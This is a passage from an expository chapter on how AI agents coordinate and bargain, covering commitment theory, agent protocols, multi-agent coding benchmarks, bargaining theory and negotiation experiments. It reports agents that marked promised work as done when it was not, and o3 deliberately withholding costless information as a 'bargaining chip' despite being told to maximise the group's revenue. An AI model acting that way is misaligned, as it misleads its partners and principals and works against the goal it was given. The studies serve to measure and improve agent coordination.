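The second kind of weak goal requires an agent that privately learns the work is done, impossible or pointless to tell its partners, even though it may stop working. Suppose A learns at two o'clock that the client has cancelled. Without a joint goal, A deletes its partial results and starts on something else, while B waits for A's file, uses the late slot on half a report, and finds out in the evening. Under the joint goal, A has to tell B at two, and B can give the slot to another team. A would also have to tell B if it discovered that the source data were corrupt or that a colleague had finished the same report last week.

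Milind Tambe described a case of this kind in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), from his work on simulated helicopter pilots. A scout flew ahead to check a battle position and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. The scout could no longer report anything, so a duty to report would not have fixed this. Its partners also needed to monitor it, or at least to stop waiting after a while.

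The definition has two practical drawbacks. Messages can get lost, so agents can't be sure of reaching full mutual belief, and designers usually settle for a message and an acknowledgement. The definition also depends on what agents believe and want, which B can't inspect in A, so B can't check whether A really has the joint goal.

### Commitments as public records

Munindar Singh avoided the second drawback by defining commitments in terms of what agents publicly do and say. In his work, including *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1999), a social commitment is an object with a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, who is owed it. A common notation is $C(d, c, p, q)$, which means that debtor $d$ owes creditor $c$ the outcome $q$ if condition $p$ is met. If A's conditional promise about the server were a commitment, $p$ would be the arrival of its data by one and $q$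 would be a free server by three.

| What happens to the commitment | How it happens at the server |
|---|---|
| Created | A tells B that it will be off by three if its data arrive by one |
| Made unconditional | The data arrive at half past twelve |
| Discharged | A leaves the server at ten to three |
| Cancelled | A, the debtor, withdraws |
| Released | B, the creditor, no longer needs the server and lets A off |
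| Violated | The data arrived in time, but A is still running at three |

The debtor can also pass the duty on to another agent, and the creditor can pass on the benefit. Anyone who reads the messages and the server log can work out the state of the commitment without knowing what A was thinking.

A group can make the duty to tell others an explicit condition of cancelling a commitment. For instance, A might be allowed to cancel only if it warns B before noon and gives up tomorrow's early slot. Unlike a promise in Burgess's sense, a commitment gives B a claim against A, but B still needs some way to make A honour it.

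### What message protocols carry

Google announced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in 2025 for agents built by different developers. Version 1.0.1 of its specification dates from 2026. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent sends it a message, and the receiver can open a task with an identifier. The task's state changes as work proceeds, with states such as submitted, working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. The receiver returns its results as files or structured data.

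These states roughly match the award and the report in the contract net, but A2A has no built-in bidding and lacks some parts of a social commitment. The agent doing the work reports its own task as completed, and the protocol does not require the other agent to check the result. It also does not record that one task is conditional on another's outcome. Two agents can exchange valid A2A messages about an invoice while one counts in dollars and the other in cents.

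In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) makes a similar complaint about A2A and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. Both protocols standardise how information travels, but not which information should go to which agent or in what order. The designers of today's agents mostly leave those choices to the models.

### Two coding agents and one codebase

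*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the models choose, using 652 tasks built from twelve open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each adds a different feature. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing one solution that contains them all, but in 77.3 per cent of the tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged automatically. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, sees only its own feature, and can message its partner at any time. At the end, the researchers merge the changes and run the tests for both features. If the merge or either set of tests fails, both agents fail.

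Working in pairs, agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. The comparison partly favours the lone agent, which reads both descriptions and sees all of its own edits, and it ignores the time that two agents might save. But a fast result that fails its tests has little value, and the lone agent's score shows that the pairs failed many tasks within the models' ability.

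On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. These figures are comparable only with one another, because the subset was clearly much easier than the whole benchmark. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work. If the features succeeded or failed independently, a success rate of 68.6 per cent for two would imply about 83 per cent for each, and therefore about 57 per cent for three and 47 per cent for four. The actual scores were well below that, so adding agents apparently lowered success by more than the extra features alone would explain.

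The agents used up to 20 per cent of their steps for messages, and most of the models had far fewer merge conflicts as a result. Yet they completed no more tasks, within the margin of error, than agents that could not communicate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. In one failed run, two agents carefully divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the code merged cleanly but did not work.

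The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes. In 21 of them, one agent had clearly stated what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't, which the researchers call a failure of expectation. In 16, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later ticked it off as done, but had not added it. The other 13 were failures of communication, such as when an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got a reply. The sample is small, and sorting the runs into categories required some judgement.

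Cohen and Levesque's duty to tell would help with the unanswered questions, but it would do little about the most common failure, in which the partner received the message and ignored it. In the case of the missing check, B worked on a separate copy and had only A's word, so it needed to see the code rather than another message about it. How far B should rely on A's word is a question of trust.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

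CooperBench agents have to do a hard programming job while coordinating with a partner. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes most of the difficulty. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each task needs four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who has what. Agents lose nothing by asking for a piece or by sending one, since the sender keeps its own copy. They are told to maximise the revenue of the whole system. The best policy is to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit finished tasks immediately. A program that did this completed about 204 tasks.

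Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.9 per cent of that figure and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 64.7 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50.4 per cent, but the stronger o3 reached only 16.9 per cent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 94.9 per cent, so it was able to ask for pieces and hand in tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15.2 per cent.

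The private reasoning of o3 suggests that it withheld information on purpose. About 39 per cent of its recorded thoughts explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining, and it described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 produced no such thoughts.

The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Its performance fell from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent when the automatic system made the requests, but it had answered 94.6 per cent of requests when its copies wrote them. The system requested every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have failed to keep up.

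A bonus for each piece shared, equal to 10 per cent of a task's value, raised o3's output by 190.7 per cent, to nearly half of the optimum. Spelling out the three-step policy raised o3's output by 82.6 per cent and almost exactly doubled GPT-5 mini's. Claude Sonnet 4's output rose 5.9 per cent with the policy and fell 4.7 per cent with the bonus, though differences that small may be chance. A designer who wants agents to help each other therefore has to find out why they aren't helping. Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between a model's general ability and its score, but they tested only eight models, all from 2025, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

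### Swarms of newer models

Newer models do well when the parts of a job are independent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The company's researchers gave 45 agents the same instructions, their own virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Agents working separately, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

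The swarm found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about 3, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The separate agents were told to stay in the main directories, and about half of the swarm's finds were outside them. Counting only those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The company also calls them complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, although those 12 are more than half of what the separate agents found. The swarm's agents divided the work without a manager, built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But none of them depended on another's work, so an agent that missed a flaw didn't set the others back.

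For a job with more dependencies, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over twelve hours. Agents submitted finished code as pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the shared version. A swarm of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests, and one of the same size running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. Many of the requests conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned those.

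Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because the typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with files that several agents had written together. None of the games were good, since they all ran too fast for people and had baffling interfaces, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether Sonnet 5's approach produces better software. Keeping to separate files may be a sensible way to divide the work, as long as somebody makes sure the files fit together.

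The swarms also had trouble starting. In an early version, 30 agents running the same model came online at the same moment, and 18 of them each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". They had the same problem as the two identical copies at the server.

*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on simulated household tasks that require agents to split up chores, do steps in the right order, share a single knife or pass objects via a table. A model's overall success rate was a poor predictor of how well it handled each of these four demands. Teams also did worse as they grew from two agents to four, especially with weaker models. Letting the agents exchange simple messages closed only part of the gap between them and a central planner that received every agent's observations. Newer models therefore still have trouble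 coordinating, but nobody has yet published a full run of CooperBench on them that would show how much of the problem remains.

### Making commitments checkable

Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange details a partner can check, such as the exact first line of a function or the place where new code will go. They noticed such exchanges in successful runs, where the agents divided roles or line ranges precisely and both confirmed the division. They did not test whether requiring such exchanges would raise the success rate.

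In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with commitments similar to Singh's. When one agent delegates work to another, the system creates a record with the outcome, the terms and a criterion for completion. The record starts as "requested" and becomes "agreed" if the second agent accepts, and rules prevent that agent from starting before then. To discharge the commitment, the second agent must submit evidence, which the first agent checks against the criterion. The first agent must also monitor the work and find a replacement if the commitment is violated, which would also have helped Tambe's helicopters.

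The researchers distributed the tools for each job among several agents, so that none could finish alone. On a benchmark with deliberate failures, their system scored 72.8 with GPT-5.4, and the best of ten other arrangements scored 66.5. They then removed its parts one at a time:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8 |
| No support links between commitments | 60.8 |
| No explicit duties for the agent that delegates | 60.4 |
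| No states such as "requested" and "agreed" | 56.6 |
| No explicit duties for the agent that accepts | 50.4 |
| No message protocol | 46.7 |

Every reduced version scored below the best competitor. This suggests that the parts depend heavily on each other and a designer who adopts only the commitment records may gain nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how agents responded when a tool failed. Their agents reported every failure, changed course after 99 per cent of them, and solved the problem in 67 per cent of those cases. In GPTSwarm, a rival system, the figures were 95.2, 95.0 and 32.5 per cent. Agents in both systems reported nearly all failures, and the advantage of Nguyen's system came from what its agents did next. The researchers also report that systems with a higher "responsibility score" did better at the tasks, but the task completion rate makes up a quarter of that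 score, so some correlation was inevitable.

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses commitments in Minecraft, where a program can check the outcome. In one task, agent A knows that a customer has ordered a crafting table, but only agent B can see which of them has to make it. If B has to make it, A offers B planks and asks B to craft and deliver the table. This creates two commitments. A owes B the planks unconditionally, and B owes A the delivered table once the program has confirmed that the planks are in B's inventory, so B doesn't have to rely on A's claim to have handed them over.

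Zhu and colleagues check separately whether the agents kept their commitments and whether they completed the original task. A and B could keep their commitments and still fail the task if they had agreed on the wrong division of labour. CooperBench agents could make the same mistake by agreeing on an interface that neither set of tests accepts.

Small models trained to send these proposals in a compact notation did as well as models that used ordinary language, and the median time to reach a commitment fell by 68.2 per cent. Most of that gain came from brevity, since sending the same fields in a wordier structured format took nearly as long as ordinary conversation. With a larger DeepSeek model, the agents completed nearly all tasks under either method, but conversation used 2.8 times as many output tokens. The commitments in this experiment made coordination more efficient than conversation,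 but not more successful. Checking is also easy in Minecraft, since planks are either in the inventory or not, but two pieces of code usually have to be run together before anyone can tell whether they share the same assumptions.

### Deciding who edits what before work starts

Muku argues that agents work too fast for warnings to help. By the time a system detects that two of them are editing the same function and alerts them, both have often finished. He proposes treating coordination as a scheduling problem. Before work starts, each item has a declared scope (the files it will change) and a list of the interfaces it relies on. Two items conflict if their scopes share a file. A planner puts conflicting items into different batches and merges any change to an interface before the work that relies on it.

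Suppose A is changing the format of invoices, B is writing a program that adds them up, and C is redesigning the login page. They edit different files, so all three can work at once. But B's program depends on the format A is changing, so the planner gives B the new format at the start and merges A's work before B's.

If the declared scopes are accurate and the agents keep to them, conflicts over files are impossible. Muku admits that this is a tautology, and that the real question is whether agents respect their scopes. In five runs with Claude Opus 4.8, no agent edited a file it had been told to leave alone. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because if agents strayed in 30 per cent of runs, five clean runs would still happen about one time in six.

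In his main experiment, which resembles the invoice example, one agent changed an amount from dollars to cents while another wrote code that used it. The changes always merged cleanly, but without coordination the combined program was wrong in all 15 runs with Opus 4.8. A warning that a teammate might be editing something made no difference. With the planner, all 15 runs succeeded. The planner also succeeded in all five runs with GPT-5-Codex and in three of five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

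The warning was deliberately vague, however, while the planner gave the second agent the exact new format. A late but detailed warning might have worked as well, but Muku did not test one. He also wrote the scopes by hand. In a real project, someone has to predict which files a job will touch before it starts, and CooperBench's agents had trouble using even plans their partners had already announced.

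*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) addresses the prediction problem by letting agents declare both the changes they will certainly make and those they might make. A control program initially reserves only the certain changes. When an agent first tries to make a possible change, the program checks it against the other agents' current reservations. The program blocks any undeclared change. Nikolaev tested this on six pairs of features from CooperBench, using DeepSeek V4 models.

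| Arrangement | Pairs that passed | Pairs that ran one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents at once, no coordination | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| All declared changes reserved at the start | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Possible changes reserved only when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| Always one agent after the other | 4 of 6 | 6 |

Reserving everything gave a perfect score, but only because no two agents ever worked at the same time. The setup in the last row also ran every pair in sequence, yet only four of the six pairs passed, so a difference of two pairs may be due to chance. Nikolaev presents the results as a check that the mechanism runs and plans a larger study with 30 pairs.

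### Does a scheduler bring the controller back?

Muku's planner has only part of the information and authority that a central controller needs. It has information about which files each agent expects to change, but not how. Its plan specifies where the agents should work and when their changes will merge, but they can ignore it. Nikolaev's control program has more power because an agent cannot write to a file without its permission. Like a central controller, it determines which agent has to wait when two want the same file, but it does not choose the agents' goals or write their code.

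This may not be a great loss, since most agents that share a codebase today work for the same company. The evidence is mixed on whether to give one party more control than this. Chen and colleagues' central planner did better than separate agents because it had everyone's information. Anthropic told some of its game-building swarms that one agent was the chief executive and the rest should take assignments from it, but this made little difference.

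Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, compared ten ways to organise a team of agents on ten web projects. They report that pipelines worked best and that close supervision by a project-manager agent lowered quality. In a pipeline, an architect, a backend programmer, a frontend programmer and a tester each hand a finished piece to the next. But in their detailed results for one project, a messaging app, supervision beat the pipeline with three of the five models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 94 with a manager and 91 in a pipeline. Each score comes from a single run, so the case against managers depends on the other nine projects. The pipeline's overall success fits Nikolaev's result, since its agents also work almost entirely in sequence and each can read what the previous one produced.

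A scheduler is harder to accept when the agents have different owners. The owners have to agree on who runs it, and all their agents stop if it fails. The schedule also depends on what the agents declare. An agent could claim half the codebase to keep others out of its way, much as a contract-net bidder could misstate its time. In Muku's planner, the first item on the list that touches a file becomes its owner, so whoever writes the list has some influence over priority. The owners could accept all this in advance, as people accept the rules of a booking system, and their agents would remain peers in everything the rules don't cover. But a schedule only decides whose change goes in first. If A's principal wants amounts in dollars and B's wants them in cents, the second change will undo the first.

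## What can peers do when their goals conflict?

When two agents both want more time on a server, they can divide the hours, so each principal gets some and the agents only have to agree on the shares. Economists have studied this kind of conflict for about a century, and agents can use their methods. Division doesn't work when one principal wants a column of amounts in dollars and another wants it in cents, because the column can hold only one of them and one principal's instruction must fail. In a conflict like this, an agent may have no authority to accept any outcome except the one its principal asked for.

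### Dividing ten hours

Suppose the server is free for ten hours this week, and A and B have to agree how to divide them. If they can't agree, neither gets any, and each falls back on slower machines elsewhere. A's fallback is worth 2 hours of server time and B's is worth 4. To each principal, every extra hour is worth the same. A will refuse anything below 2 hours and B anything below 4, but that still leaves every split that gives A between 2 and 6 hours and B the rest.

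Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the outcome that gives the largest product of the two gains over the fallbacks. If A gets $x$ hours, that product is

$$(x-2)\,\big((10-x)-4\big) = (x-2)(6-x) = -x^2 + 8x - 12.$$

The product of the two gains is highest where its slope, $8 - 2x$, is zero, so $x = 4$. A gets 4 hours and B gets 6, so each gains 2 hours over its fallback and the product is 4. A split of 3 and 7 would give only 1 × 3 = 3.

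Multiplying gains looks arbitrary, but Nash derived the rule from a few conditions that he thought any reasonable bargain should meet. A set of university lecture notes, *Bargaining*, gives them in their modern form:

- **Efficiency.** No other available outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other.
- **Symmetry.** If the agents' positions are interchangeable, they get the same payoff.
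- **Independence of scale.** Measuring one agent's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options that the agents would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

Only the product rule meets all four conditions. To prove this, Nash rescaled the payoffs so that the point with the highest product became (1, 1), and showed that the payoffs at any available point then add up to at most 2. He enlarged the set of options into a symmetrical one whose payoffs also add up to at most 2. Efficiency and symmetry require choosing (1, 1) from the larger set, and removing the extra options doesn't change that choice.

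Because of the condition on scale, Nash's rule doesn't require comparing A's payoffs with B's. This removes a difficulty with the payoff tables for the server, where a 3 for A and a 3 for B didn't mean that their principals were equally pleased. Economists have argued more about the condition on irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different set of four conditions and also reached a unique solution, in which each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A's job can't use more than 5 hours. A can then gain at most 3 hours and B at most 4. Nash's split stays at 4 and 6, because nobody was going to choose the lost options. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A's share falls to about 3.7 hours. Two agents could therefore fail to agree even if both act fairly, because their designers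 chose different definitions of fairness.

Nash also allowed bargains that use chance. In the earlier case where each job needs the whole afternoon, an agent gets 3 from running its job and 1 from giving way, so a coin toss gives each agent 2 on average. The agent that loses the toss has to accept the result.

His model assumes that both agents are fully rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. It also assumes that neither can affect the other without consent, which excludes sabotage. The agents' knowledge of each other's fallbacks matters most here. For each hour that A adds to its fallback, its share of the server rises by half an hour. If A rents another machine and its fallback rises from 2 hours to 4, each agent gets 5 hours. A gets the same result if it falsely claims to have rented one and B believes it. If both exaggerate and the claimed fallbacks add up to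 more than ten hours, they will find no deal, although a deal would give them 4 hours to share beyond their true fallbacks.

### One concession at a time

Nash's rule specifies a division but not how agents would reach it. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin supplied a procedure, the monotonic concession protocol, which Endriss calls a textbook example in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (2006). Both agents propose a deal at the same time. In each later round, each agent either makes its proposal better for the other or repeats it. They agree when either agent finds the other's proposal at least as good for itself as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the talks end and each agent gets its fallback.

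The protocol leaves open who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested in 1930 that it should be the agent with more to lose from a breakdown. Let $u_i(x)$ be agent $i$'s gain over its fallback from deal $x$, and let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be its own and the other agent's latest proposals. Its willingness to risk conflict is

$$Z_i = \frac{u_i(x_i) - u_i(x_j)}{u_i(x_i)},$$

the loss from accepting the other's proposal divided by the loss from a breakdown. The agent with the lower number concedes, by just enough to make the other agent's number the lower one. If the numbers are equal, both concede.

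Suppose A and B bargain over whole hours. A opens by asking for 6, the most B could accept, while B opens slightly more modestly with 7.

| Round | A asks for | B asks for | $Z_A$ | $Z_B$ | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 7 hours | (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 | (3 − 0)/3 = 1 | A concedes |
| 2 | 4 hours | 7 hours | (2 − 1)/2 = 0.50 | (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33 | B concedes |
| 3 | 4 hours | 6 hours | | | They agree |

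A has more reason to avoid a breakdown in round 1, because B's proposal would still give A a gain of 1 hour, while A's would give B nothing. A has to drop to 4 hours because at 5 both numbers would be 0.67, and B would not yet have to concede alone. If B had opened with its best deal of 8 hours, as it should under Zeuthen's strategy, both would have conceded in every round and reached the same split.

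They end at Nash's division because $Z_A \le Z_B$ holds exactly when A's proposal has the lower product of gains, so the agent with the lower product always moves. The product was 4 × 0 = 0 for A's first proposal, 1 × 3 = 3 for B's, and 2 × 2 = 4 for A's second.

The last step can fail when the two proposals have equal products, as they would if A could get 3 hours or 5 but not 4. Both agents should then concede, and a coin toss decides the outcome. But an agent that expects the other to concede does better by standing firm, and if both stand firm they lose the deal. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, describes a simpler protocol without this flaw. Each agent makes one proposal, the proposal with the higher product wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. He then asks why anyone would agree to use it. Rosenschein and Zlotkin answer, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented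 Domains*, that designers should prefer rules under which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone and, among those, rules that maximise the product.

Both protocols also give agents a reason to lie about their work. In one of Endriss's examples, Ann and Bob each have letters for the same two addresses, one twice as far from the post office as the other. They agree to each deliver all the letters for one address. Whoever goes to the near address saves 4 units of walking and the other saves 2, so they toss a coin and each expects to save 3. If Bob hides his letter for the near address, he appears to save nothing by going to the far one. Under the product rule, he is then certain to get the near address, where he also delivers the hidden letter.

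### When each side knows only its own value

Private information causes trouble under any procedure. Suppose B has booked a slot and A wants to buy it. Only A knows what the slot is worth to A, and only B knows what it is worth to B. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rule can then do all of these things:

- make honesty each side's best strategy when the other is honest;
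- leave neither side expecting to do worse than if it had stayed out;
- work without money from a third party;
- complete the sale whenever the slot is worth more to A than to B.

The result covers every kind of haggling as well as formal auctions. It requires two risk-neutral parties whose values are independent and can fall anywhere within a continuous range. The two ranges must overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal is worth making.

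The conditions conflict over payment. A rule can make both agents honest by charging A what B says the slot is worth and paying B what A says it is worth, because each agent's own figure then affects only whether the sale happens. But if the slot is worth $70 to A and $40 to B, A pays $40 and B receives $70, so someone else has to supply the other $30.

If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible rule completes a sale only when the slot is worth at least $25 more to A than to B. That happens 28 per cent of the time, although a sale would be worthwhile 50 per cent of the time. The lost deals are those that would have gained the two sides less than $25 in total, so they still get 84 per cent of the possible gains.

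The theorem doesn't apply when a deal is certain to be worthwhile. If the slot is never worth more than $40 to B or less than $60 to A, a fixed price of $50 always works. The theorem also assumes that one side initially owns the whole slot. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that an efficient rule can exist if the parties start with roughly equal shares, because neither then knows whether it will buy or sell. Peers that use the same server may therefore do better to own it jointly than to give each slot to whichever peer books it first.

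### Agents that bargain for people

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how a model interviewed each employee about what they would sell, what they wanted and what they would pay. Each agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated in a chat channel without consulting anyone. In the real version of the market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

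The company also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Haiku 4.5 as an agent. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Buyers and sellers were not matched at random, so part of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

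The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a gap that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

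Stronger models also got better terms in other experiments. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family got better deals than smaller ones, whether buying or selling, and the seller's model affected prices more than the buyer's. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) scores how much of the available bargaining range a model keeps when it buys from simulated suppliers. Accepting the first quote scores 0.50. The 18 models tested scored from 0.596 (Kimi K2.6) to 0.811 (Claude Opus 4.7).

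A stronger model's advantage is less reliable when the two agents come from different companies. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much it could resell. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model got the better terms, and replacing GPT-5.2 as buyer with GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. But Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's strongest models at the time, kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' leading models. When the same model played both sides, buyers got 40 per cent on average with OpenAI's models and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Some models apparently give a lot away as sellers, whatever their general ability. These results are consistent with Project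 Deal, where every agent was a Claude. A principal whose agent will face another company's model should check how the agent negotiates in its role as buyer or seller, since a general ranking may mislead.

Ability had a clearer effect on whether deals were sound. The three weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the three strongest never did. A short program could check each contract for a loss before the agent accepts it. The strongest models also captured 98.9 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest. These results don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the seller in this game had no private information and both sides knew a deal was worth making.

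Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose with every round of delay. Of the factors they varied, these losses had the largest effect on how the agents divided the gains, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation that the design produced. An impatient agent concedes because it loses more by waiting. A principal can tell an agent to act more patiently than the principal is, so instructions can matter a great deal, even though a tough tone made no clear difference in Project Deal.

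Agents can also lose by not shopping around. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered meals and hired contractors from businesses' agents. When the offers were equally good, the agents took the first one 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely took the third. The paper reports that answering first gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to make an offer only 4.5 times as often as the third. With three well-matched businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers, but agents chose worse when given more search results. Claude Sonnet 4's customers lost 65.4 per cent of their benefit when the results rose from 3 to 100.

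In Nash's terms, a second offer gives an agent a better fallback, so an agent that never waits for one bargains from a weak position. The models in this market all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more likely to wait.

### When both do better by restraint

Some conflicts concern how agents use a resource after they have divided it. Suppose A and B run jobs at the same time every night and have agreed to use half of the server's memory each. Either can secretly take more, which speeds up its own job and slows down the other's.

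| | B keeps to half | B takes more |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to half** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A takes more** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Taking more gets A 5 rather than 3 if B keeps to half, and 1 rather than 0 if B also takes more. The same holds for B, so both take more and get 1, although each would get 3 if both kept to half. Game theorists write $T$ for the temptation to cheat (5), $R$ for the reward for mutual restraint (3), $P$ for the payoff when both cheat (1) and $S$ for the payoff for being cheated (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever $T > R > P > S$.

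If the agents meet every night, each has something to lose tomorrow. Suppose both keep to half until one takes more, and from then on both take more for ever. Let the discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight of tomorrow's payoff relative to tonight's. It can also include the chance that there will be another night at all. An agent that always keeps to half gets

$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

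An agent that cheats tonight gets $T$ once and $P$ on every later night, or $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Restraint is at least as good if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ gives $R \ge (1-\delta)T + \delta P$, and therefore

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

In the example the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At $\delta = 0.8$, restraint is worth 15 and cheating 9, but at $\delta = 0.3$, restraint is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. A bigger temptation requires more patience, so if $T$ were 9, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

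Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Cheating every night is also an equilibrium, so the agents again have to choose among several. If both know that Friday is the last night, neither has anything to lose by cheating then, which removes the reason for restraint on Thursday and on every night before it. The threat also works only if A can see how much memory B used and still remembers it the next day. One mistaken reading would end cooperation for good, so a milder response, such as retaliating once and then forgiving, is often better. The same incentives can also sustain cooperation that harms outsiders, such as price-fixing among sellers.

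Anthropic reports that language-model agents did badly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same moment, and their rewards collapsed.

### The commitment problem

Agents that meet only once have no future dealings to lose by breaking an agreement. Suppose A has booked the server for today and B for tomorrow, but B's urgent job is today and A's is tomorrow. The server is worth 5 to an agent on its urgent day and 2 on the other day. If they swap, each gets 5 instead of 2. But once B has used today's slot, it can gain another 2 by keeping tomorrow's as well, leaving A with nothing. A foresees this and refuses to swap. Both would be better off by 3 if B could bind itself to give up tomorrow's slot.

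This is the commitment problem. A binding commitment solves it by changing what B gains from breaking its word. B could leave a deposit worth more than 2, which goes to A if B doesn't hand over the slot. Or a booking system could exchange the two slots in a single step, so B can't keep both. Both remedies need something outside the two agents, such as a party to hold the deposit.

Binding yourself can also be a mistake. If A commits to use half the memory whatever happens, B takes more and A gets 0. A should instead commit to use half if B has made the same commitment, and to take more if not. B then gets 3 by making the commitment and 1 by refusing, so it commits, and the two cooperate even if they meet only once. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of this idea in 2004 in which agents submit programs that can read each other's code. A simple program of this kind cooperates only with an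 exact copy of itself, so even an extra comment in the other program prevents cooperation. Conditional commitments are harder for language-model agents, because B usually can't see A's model or instructions, and A's principal can change either at short notice.

The same tools also make threats stronger. For example, when the server has time for only one job, an agent can threaten to run its job no matter what. If both agents commit to this threat before hearing from each other, both jobs crash.

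### Three agents and one backend

After seeing something similar in real use, Anthropic set up a conflict that agents could not settle by dividing the work. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Each copy was told to use a different programming language. The copies worked on separate virtual machines, and the backend ran on a fourth that all three could change. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

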